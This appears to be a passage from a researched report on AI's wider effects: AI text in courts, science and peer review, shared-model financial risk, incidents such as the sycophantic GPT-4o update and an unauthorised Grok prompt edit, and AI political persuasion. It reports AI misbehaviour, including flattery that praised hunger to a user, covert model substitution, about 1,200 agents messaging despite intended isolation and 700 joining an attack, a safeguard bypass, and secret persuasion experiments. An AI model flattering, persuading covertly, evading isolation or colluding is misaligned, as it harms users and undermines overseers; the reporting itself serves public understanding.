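Boboris wrote that AI tools are helping drive the increase, and telescoper blamed them for most of it, but neither measured how much the tools contributed. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026), so part of the growth may reflect more research about AI.

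### Changing the rules for what gets in

The cap was arXiv's third change of this kind in about a year. It first stepped up enforcement against review articles and opinion pieces in computer science, because language models had made them "fast and easy to write", as 404 Media reported. Authors must now get such papers through peer review elsewhere first. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked model output, such as references to nonexistent papers.

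Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science on the site depend on how much time volunteers have, even though AI tools can take a researcher from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which makes a rejection a bigger setback.

In 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rejected 178 submissions for AI use from the track for position papers, which argue for a view. That was 18.4% of the track's submissions. The organisers relied mainly on Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into passages and classifies each one, and rejected papers in which it flagged at least half of the passages.

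*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an idea of how often such a decision might be wrong. Pangram classed about 3% of short, human-written reviews as AI-generated when a model had only polished them. If its mistakes on different passages were independent, the chance of it misclassifying ten or more passages in a polished paper of 20 would be less than one in a billion. But it could repeatedly misclassify the work of an author whose natural style resembles a model's, and the study has no data on how often that happens. The NeurIPS organisers also asked authors to declare their use of AI and looked for suspicious patterns of submission.

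### More lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts have also received more filings since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025. The share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.33% before the release to 16.94% afterwards. Their filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly, so a general increase in litigation does not explain the rise. The share had been nearly flat before the release and then climbed by about three percentage points a year, which is consistent with people gradually learning what the tools could do.

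To look for signs of AI in the complaints, Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 of them on how uniform their sentence lengths were, how often they used words common in AI writing, and how varied their vocabulary was. Some people have always written this way, so Cohen-Sasson took the share of newer complaints that passed a set threshold and subtracted the share of older ones that did. The remaining share was 13.9% for newer complaints written freely and 4.3% for those on court templates, which leave less room for a model's style to show.

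These figures probably can't account for the whole rise. The extra filings make up about 35% of the later total. Even if the 13.9% applied to every self-represented plaintiff, it would account for less than half of the extra filings. The remaining plaintiffs may have used AI in ways the score misses, or had other reasons to go to court alone. The study shows that filings rose and their style changed, but not that AI caused the rise.

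The flagged complaints cited more law but were no more successful. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the rest, so a few frequent litigants using chatbots are unlikely to explain the pattern.

### How much of the text comes from a model

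Researchers can estimate how much text models write without identifying which documents they wrote. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences that people wrote before ChatGPT and in 5% of sentences that a model writes. If it appears in 2% of new sentences, the model probably wrote (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%, of them. The actual method combines many words, because the use of any one word can change with fashion.

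*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 company press releases and 15,919 United Nations press releases. Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and model text in known proportions. Its estimates were off by at most 3.3 percentage points and were generally too high. For complaints, it estimated a true share of 17.5% as 19.4%, so the true share behind the published 17.7% may be about 16%. But the method misses model text that people have edited heavily, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their results as a lower bound. Nobody knows how large this second error is.

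Other researchers classify documents one by one. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) applied a classifier to summaries of Japanese research grants. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) returned to word frequencies, but used them to estimate how many papers had any help from a model.

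| Text | Period | Estimate | What it counts | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer complaints | August 2024 | 17.7% | Text written or substantially changed by a model | Liang and colleagues |
| Company press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% | The same | Liang and colleagues |
| UN press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% | The same | Liang and colleagues |
| US government sources | Early 2026 | 5% | Text flagged as AI-generated | Atkinson and O'Bryan |
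| Chinese government sources | Early 2026 | 7% | The same | Atkinson and O'Bryan |
| Japanese grant summaries | Fiscal year 2026 | 19.2% | Summaries classed as AI-generated | KAKENHI study |
| Biomedical papers | End of 2025 | 89% | Papers with any model-assisted writing | Biomedical study |

The gap between 5% and 89% comes partly from different definitions. A biomedical paper counts if a model helped with the writing at all, whereas the government figures measure how much of the text looks generated. Scientists may also use models more than officials do, but the table can't show how much more.

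The two government averages are too uncertain to rank the countries, with ranges of 1% to 11% for the United States and 2% to 12% for China. Differences between offices are more informative. Pangram flagged 13% of the text from China's internet regulator and 10% of the text in a US Army journal, but none in news from the White House science office. Pangram's maker helped fund the study, and there is little independent evidence of how well the detector handles Chinese.

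Liang and colleagues found that growth flattened from late 2023, either because most willing users had already started or because newer models had become harder to detect. On the public web, at least, growth has since sped up. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated that about one in four pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The complaint and press-release figures are two years old and may well be too low.

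### Are the texts more alike?

Peer review is one of the few areas where researchers have measured sameness as well as volume. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. EditLens, a detector also from Pangram, had classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated.

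The researchers converted each review into an embedding and compared reviews of different papers. Similarity averaged 0.486 among AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the others. The effect is real but small. If similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-generated reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time.

In a simulation with 60 of the papers, the gap was much larger. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646 when GPT-5.1 wrote them all and 0.553 when Claude did, compared with 0.470 for human reviewers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews each appeared for fewer than 1%. Each simulated set came from a single model with fixed instructions, whereas real reviewers presumably used several models and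 wrote their own prompts. That probably explains most of the difference and suggests that variety among models and users still makes reviews less alike.

In the simulation, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores, so a second AI review adds less independent judgment than the paper's author might hope. A typical ICLR paper gets about four reviews. If each has an independent 21% chance of being AI-generated, about one paper in five gets at least two AI-generated reviews.

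That estimate depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared a detector of the same name with EditLens on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. EditLens classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and another 32% as refined by a model. Sem-Detect classed only 5% as AI-generated but 61% as refined. If 5% of reviews were AI-generated, only about one paper in 70 would get two or more of them. Both detectors classed more than half of the reviews as either generated or refined by a model.

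*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found a steady rise in AI-generated content in reviews from 2022 to 2025. Its figures for 2025 were about 20% at ICLR and 12% at *Nature Communications*, according to *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026). The detector made no mistakes on reviews from 2021, but it had been trained on those same reviews, so that result is weak evidence of its accuracy on later ones.

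### How a shared model could deepen a fall in prices

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the whole British financial system. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), it warned that if many traders rely on a few AI models or datasets, they could come to hold the same assets and sell them at the same time. An invented example shows how one piece of news could then set off several rounds of selling.

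Ten funds use the same model to choose bonds, and each has put £100 million into the same bond. Each fund borrowed £80 million of that, and the lenders require that its assets never exceed five times its own capital. When an ambiguous report about the bond's issuer appears, the model classifies it as bad news at all ten funds, and each moves £20 million from the bond into something else.

Suppose every £100 million of sales lowers the bond's price by 1%. The ten funds have sold £200 million, so the price falls by 2%. Each fund loses £1.6 million on the £80 million it still holds, which reduces its capital from £20 million to £18.4 million. It is now allowed to own only £92 million of assets but has £98.4 million, so it must sell another £6.4 million of the bond, whatever the model now recommends. The ten funds' forced sales push the price down by a further 0.64%, which causes new losses and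 more forced sales. Each round is smaller than the last, and the price settles about 2.9% below where it began.

If the ten funds had used different models and bought different bonds, only one would have sold this bond, and its price would have fallen by about 0.21%. Ten sellers cause a fall nearly fourteen times as large, because each fund's sales also reduce the other nine's capital. With more borrowing or fewer buyers, each round of selling could be larger than the last, much as a behaviour spreads when its reproduction number is above 1.

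No fund in the example has broken a rule or taken a risk that looks unreasonable by itself. The committee is concerned that firms do not consider how their sales affect everyone else. It also said that trading models could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

If many banks and insurers judge borrowers using a component with the same hidden flaw, they may all underprice the same risk for years and then cut lending together when the losses arrive. The committee compared this with the mispricing of debt before the 2008 crisis.

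AI could also make markets steadier. The committee noted that better analysis might keep funds from borrowing so much against one asset, and that portfolios tailored to each client could make investors' holdings less alike. In the simulated trading described earlier, agents kept prices close to true value until they all read the same false comments.

When the committee published its paper, autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread, and the committee did not base its warning on an episode in which language-model agents had moved a market. The 2008 crisis and the 2010 flash crash both happened before such agents existed. A year after the paper, the Bank was still testing the risk through scenarios and simulations, with herding as one focus, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Tracing a real episode to language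 models would require trading records that show which orders came from which model and what input each model had received beforehand. Prices alone would not show whether the orders came from a shared model or from many people reacting sensibly to the same news.

### Depending on one supplier

A shared supplier can cause trouble even if its model makes no mistakes. If many banks use the same rented model to handle customers' requests, an outage could stop payments at all of them at once. The committee cited the worldwide IT failure of July 2024, in which a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted banking and many other services. The danger depends on how many firms use a supplier and how quickly they could switch. British regulators have new rules for suppliers they consider critical.

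Researchers have measured dependence more precisely in science. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, compiled 268,694 papers that cite large pre-trained models and used a classifier to identify which had actually used one. Counting citations alone would have overstated use by 141%, because many papers mention a model only as background.

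AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, accounted for 41% of the uses in biology and 65% of those in chemistry between 2019 and 2024. But only 2.8% of biology papers and 1.4% of chemistry papers used any such model in 2024, so the heavy dependence is limited to a small group. AlphaFold 2 is not a language model, and laboratories can run their own copies, so an outage at its developer would not stop them. An error in its predictions, however, could affect them all.

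### Agents, or people with chatbots?

Few of these records can show whether an agent was involved. A detector examines only the text, and a complaint that someone pasted from a chatbot may be identical to one that an agent wrote and filed by itself. Cohen-Sasson had no data on how individual plaintiffs used AI, and arXiv's monthly totals don't distinguish a researcher who used AI to polish an abstract from one whose agents ran the study. OpenRouter could separate agents from people, at least roughly, because it had records of request times and tool use. A court or journal would need similar evidence of how each text was produced and submitted.

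The records rarely identify the model either. Atkinson and O'Bryan consider reliable identification the most important technical improvement to their method. If one model wrote the 21% of ICLR reviews that EditLens classed as AI-generated, an update to that model could change the tone or standards of a fifth of the conference's reviews. If ten unrelated models wrote equal shares, an update to one of them would affect about 2%.

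## Cases in which one change or failure reached many users

When a provider's own change goes wrong, the cause is usually clearer than in cases known from court records and journals, because the company often publishes an account with dates and causes. The company has a reputation to protect, but some of its account can be checked against users' reports and outside records.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

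On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with lines in praise of hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

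The change was in the model's weights. OpenAI had combined several training adjustments that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward signal, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the adjustments together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

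OpenAI's checks before the launch had a similar weakness. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

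By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it edited ChatGPT's system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million active users. The number who used the faulty version is unknown.

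It is also uncertain whether the update reached other companies' products. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT ran its own custom version of GPT-4o. A product that requested a fixed version of GPT-4o through the API would therefore have kept its old behaviour. But OpenAI also offered developers an alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", which was supposed to follow the version in ChatGPT. Products that used this alias are the most likely to have received the flattering model.

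### One edit to Grok's instructions

Grok is a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On the social network X, its @grok account replies whenever someone tags it. On 14 May 2025, the account began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about something else. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, reported dozens of such replies.

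In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the Grok account's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person had got around xAI's review process, and xAI did not identify them.

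The edit affected only replies written under that prompt, so it should not have reached other companies' products built on Grok. But the replies were public, so people who had never tagged the account could read them.

xAI stopped the replies by correcting the prompt, which is much faster than retraining a model. Its statement, issued on the evening of 15 May, gives the time of the edit but not of the correction, so the exact duration is unclear. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, as IT-Online reported, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch for problems around the clock.

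xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. Soon after the May edit, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not made clear whether the same edit was responsible.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also gave a small number of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew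 the models from everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected that other companies' models, and its own weaker ones, could do everything the researchers had gotten Fable to do.

In this case the shared component was access to Anthropic's servers. Willison (2026) wrote a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model that was still available.

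The cut-off then spread through resellers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. APIYI (2026), a smaller reseller, paused its own supply because AWS had done so, and its customers lost the model too. Its notice was dated 26 minutes after Willison's script failed.

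Products built on Fable handled the loss in different ways. GitHub had offered the model in ten places, from code editors to a phone app. It suspended Fable throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but users could still pick other Claude models (GitHub, 2026). Cosmic, a service for managing website content, moved every agent that relied on Fable to Opus 4.8. Spiro (2026) writes in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that the agents kept running without interruption, though this is the company's own account and also advertises its product.

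The code editor Cursor sent requests for Fable to its own model, Composer 2.5, while the menu still showed Fable as selected. The user Paul_Harker, in *[Bug] I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead*, reported this as a fault. Cursor replied that Fable was unavailable and agreed that the display was confusing, since no message told users about the switch.

Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, puts Anthropic's total business customers at a reported 300,000. Neither number measures how many people depended on Fable. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and GitHub's business customers could use it only if an administrator had switched it on.

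The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that exports no longer needed a licence. Fable returned on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was working on Amazon's model service that day.

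Anthropic restored the service with a newly trained filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stopped more harmless coding requests than before and passed them to Opus 4.8. At Cosmic, agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back, so a temporary withdrawal could permanently change which model a customer used.

Digital Today reported growing interest in open-weight models. Marc Warner, the chief technology officer of Accenture, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access to such systems. Yet 43% of organisations in a survey cited in the same article put cost and performance ahead of concerns about relying on foreign suppliers. The withdrawal was a mild test of dependence, since customers could switch to a slightly weaker model from the same company. Customers can also lose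 access to a model through a supplier's own decision. In September 2026, IDC (2026) described OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from Cursor's menu.

### A compromised library between products and models

LiteLLM is a software library that lets a product send requests to many companies' models in one format. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of it on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. These versions sent the attackers passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe the attackers obtained its publishing credentials through a compromised security scanner (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026).

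Anyone who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version could have received the altered code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), this included projects whose developers had never chosen LiteLLM, because some agent frameworks install it automatically. Developers who had specified an older version did not receive the altered code, much as a product that uses a fixed model version avoids a bad update.

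OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that build and test programs. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and affected organisations did not necessarily lose credentials.

LiteLLM states that PyPI quarantined the altered versions after about 40 minutes. NHS Digital, which issues security alerts to British health services, puts the delay at almost three hours. The quarantine stopped new installations, but the harm could continue long afterwards because a stolen key works until its owner replaces it.

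LiteLLM then tightened its release process. On 21 October, attackers got through again, and the company's own system built, signed and published another malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). A digital signature is meant to show users that a release is genuine, but this one offered no protection because LiteLLM's system had signed the malicious code.

### Influence, dependence and contagion

The GPT-4o and Grok cases are the best evidence that a single change can influence what people believe or choose, because both altered the advice or claims that users read. However, they show only that users were exposed, since neither company published a measurement of whether anyone changed their mind or acted differently. GPT-4o is more likely to have influenced users, because OpenAI acknowledged that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and flattery is easy to accept. Grok's replies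 were so far off topic that many readers probably dismissed them.

OpenAI did not intend to make its model flatter people, but the flattery appeared wherever ChatGPT used the new weights. The person who edited Grok's prompt, by contrast, was trying to get a political message to the public, and did not need many fake accounts because one automated account was already answering anyone who tagged it.

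The withdrawal of Fable mainly shows dependence on a supplier. It may also have influenced some choices indirectly, since different models buy different products and make different mistakes. Cursor's users may have judged an answer from Composer believing it came from Fable. Nobody measured what the substitution changed. The LiteLLM attack shows dependence on shared software, and there is no sign that it altered any model's answers.

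In these four cases, each product received the change or failure from a supplier, and the agents did not need to communicate. In July 2026, by contrast, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. This account comes from an August investigation by the evaluation group METR, as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

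This difference affects how a provider can end a problem. When OpenAI restored the old weights and xAI corrected one prompt, new answers improved everywhere. But if agents have already passed an idea to each other through messages or shared files, correcting the agent that started it doesn't remove those copies.

### Faults that nobody reports

All of these failures were easy to notice. ChatGPT's tone changed within two days, Grok answered questions users had not asked, and requests for Fable produced errors. Companies routinely detect much smaller faults if they produce errors. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that an average of 1.4% of requests failed over four and a half hours on 16 July. If a model had instead recommended one brand 1.4% more often than it should, every request would have succeeded and no error would have been logged.

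A slight bias can affect more recommendations than a glaring fault if it lasts longer. Suppose a model recommends one of two equally good suppliers a million times a day. A fault that changes 30% of its recommendations for two days affects 600,000 of them. A bias that raises one supplier's share from 50% to 51% changes 10,000 a day, or 3.65 million in a year.

A shop that receives 1,000 of these recommendations would probably miss the bias, because chance alone moves a supplier's share by more than 1.6 percentage points about a third of the time. The provider could detect it from a single day's total, but only if it knew that the unbiased share was 50%. For most real products, nobody knows the unbiased share.

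Some of these cases could easily have gone unreported if the details had been different. If the edit to Grok's prompt had applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have taken the replies for the model's ordinary view. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, and it had already released several updates to the model's personality without a launch test for that trait. A smaller increase in flattery might have stayed in place. The rollback removed the sudden increase, but it does not show how much the earlier version flattered people.

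Users also have trouble noticing when a service quietly gives them less than they asked for. On 10 June 2026, Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic had reversed a policy that covertly limited Fable's usefulness for AI research, a day after the model's release. Users who ran into the limit could have mistaken it for a lack of ability. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user suspected that Opus 4.8 was answering some requests meant for Fable, and learned that Cursor has no separate indicator for this.

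People are more likely to notice a fault that produces no error messages if it changes a number they already watch, such as a bill. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM stopped some coding agents from reusing text that a model had already processed. The answers were still correct, but customers who reported the problem were paying two to three times as much for the same work. LiteLLM fixed it after six days. A model's bias toward certain job applicants or products does not raise bills in this way, so people are less likely to notice it.

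The reported cases are a poor guide to how often shared models go wrong or how long a typical fault lasts, because they include only faults that someone noticed. Those faults ended within hours, days or weeks, but an unnoticed bias can continue indefinitely. Researchers found the unannounced shift in Gemini's shopping preferences only because they had happened to run the same experiment twice.

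## Coordinated AI personas in politics

A political campaigner who can't change a provider's weights or system prompts can still rent a model and use it to run many social media accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that such accounts could do far more than the political bots of the past decade. The article combines experimental results with predictions, and some steps of its argument have much better evidence than others.

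### What personas could do that bots could not

Older bot networks mostly repeat one message, and people write the script and set the schedule. Platforms can find the accounts by their suspiciously similar behavior. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words, adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. A thousand such personas could each cast doubt on an election count in a different tone, answer objections and remember past arguments.

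Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a Twitter campaign in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove some limits on campaigns like this, such as the cost and slow pace of human work. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so unchanged opinions do not prove that it failed.

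The main risk the article describes is synthetic consensus. If personas express the same view in communities that rarely interact, readers will see agreement that seems to cross political lines. People often adjust their opinions to match what their peers appear to think. A reader who mistakes one campaigner's thousand personas for unrelated people may count them as a thousand independent opinions instead of one.

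Swarms could also harass people. Thousands of personas might abuse a journalist or politician in ways that look spontaneous and change with the target's responses. The target may withdraw from public life before a platform's staff establish that the abuse is coordinated.

Text that personas post may also end up in the training data of later models. Schroeder and colleagues point to the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that repeats articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are hard to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant for the software that collects training data. If a widely used model learned a planted claim from this data, the claim could appear in every product built on that model, with no further work by the campaigner.

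| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI can change political views in conversation | Large experiments with people |
| Agents can coordinate without a detailed script | Simulations with AI agents |
| A committed minority can overturn a group's convention | Experiments with people and agents, on arbitrary choices |
| Agreement among several AI voices changes opinions | Small experiments with people |
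| Planted text changes later models | An experiment with state media, but only inference for swarms |
| Harassment by personas silences critics | Inference |
| Doubts spread by personas weaken courts and elections | Inference |

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks in Africa, cites an experiment by Waight and colleagues. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on it made open-weight models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. This shows that propaganda can change a model once it is in the training data, but not that a swarm's posts would enter that data or make up enough of it to affect the model.

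The *Science* article itself calls the harms "conditional claims", because they depend on how platforms rank posts, moderate them and make money.

### How far one conversation moves political views

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the AI moved them an average of 9.4 points toward its position. Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training raised the estimated shift to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

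A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers about 7 points, and a conversation with it was 41% more persuasive. A social media post is more like the message than the conversation, and its readers, unlike the study participants, are not paid to finish it.

Tailoring added little here, although Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to tailor their appeals to each community. Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to increased the shift by an average of 0.4 points. Telling it to present facts and evidence worked much better, increasing persuasion by 27% over a plain instruction to be persuasive. But the instruction to use facts and evidence also made some models less accurate: 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate with it, compared with 78% without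 it.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI conversations with voters about real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The AI argued for one of the two leading candidates and changed voters' preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the experiments. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might not carry over to real politics.

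*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study that followed people for longer, compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that the AI is more persuasive mainly because it makes more claims in the same time.

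Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. A campaign that reached voters only once, many months before an election, would therefore lose most of its effect. These experiments do not show whether repeated contact would prevent the loss.

### When nobody has to listen

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a field experiment involving repeated contact. They built an AI assistant that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the assistant began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. It did this for eight weeks without telling them. Other participants kept an ordinary assistant, and some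 of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and 21 points for the open conversation.

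Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it. Assignment to hidden persuasion raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If that argument had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, so rarity explains only about half of the drop from 0.36. A passing mention was also much weaker than a sustained argument.

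The effect also did not clearly build up over the eight weeks. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This is evidence against the idea that a persistent AI gradually wears down resistance, at least when it makes only brief remarks. Participants also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although their trust in it did not measurably fall.

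The experiment tested an assistant that waits for its user to raise a subject, whereas personas can join political arguments already under way. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, tailored to traits such as age and political views that the system had inferred from users' posts (*How Far Did They Go?*, 2026). Users and moderators objected to the deception when they learned of it. The case shows that personas can take part in a political forum for months, but the number of comments doesn't measure how many opinions they changed.

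### Does the number of voices matter?

If synthetic consensus works, several voices should have an effect that one voice with the same arguments does not. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this with 94 people, who each discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. They varied only the number of agents presenting the arguments.

Groups of three agents that disagreed with a participant moved the participant's opinion an average of 0.51 points towards their view on a six-point scale. With one agent, opinions moved 0.16 points away from the agent's view. Five agents had no more effect than three. The advantage of three agents appeared on only one of the two issues, so the result may not generalize well.

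Participants felt more social pressure with several agents but did not find their arguments more accurate. One participant compared the five agents to a high-school clique. Some of this pressure came from the study's design, because a host told participants that the agents agreed with each other. On social media, readers usually have to notice such agreement themselves.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, placed each of 127 people in a group chat with three agents. For some participants, all three agents argued against their view throughout. For others, only one did, or one did at first and the other two joined later. On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences between the groups were smaller and less consistent.

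Three opponents also make more opposing arguments than one, so this study isolates the effect of agreement less well than Song and colleagues' does. Its most useful result may be that when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often inferred that they were coordinated and held more firmly to their original view. When the agents gradually came to share an opinion, some participants grew more confident, but others suspected a set-up.

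The two studies also suggest different reasons why agreement might sway people. Song and colleagues' participants seem to have wanted to fit in, while Lee and Lee's changed their minds most on factual questions, where other people's opinions can serve as evidence. A campaign whose personas pass as human might strengthen both effects, since people may treat ten copies of an AI as a single source, though it also risks more if readers find out the personas are AI.

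Coordination can matter in another way, by helping a message spread. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones. The campaign agents always had the same goal, which was to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The researchers changed only how much they knew about each other and whether they could plan together:

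| What campaign agents had | Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary agents | Comments per post | Average size of a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shared goal | 0.75 | 0.33 | 3.84 |
| The goal and their teammates' identities | 1.02 | 0.34 | 4.26 |
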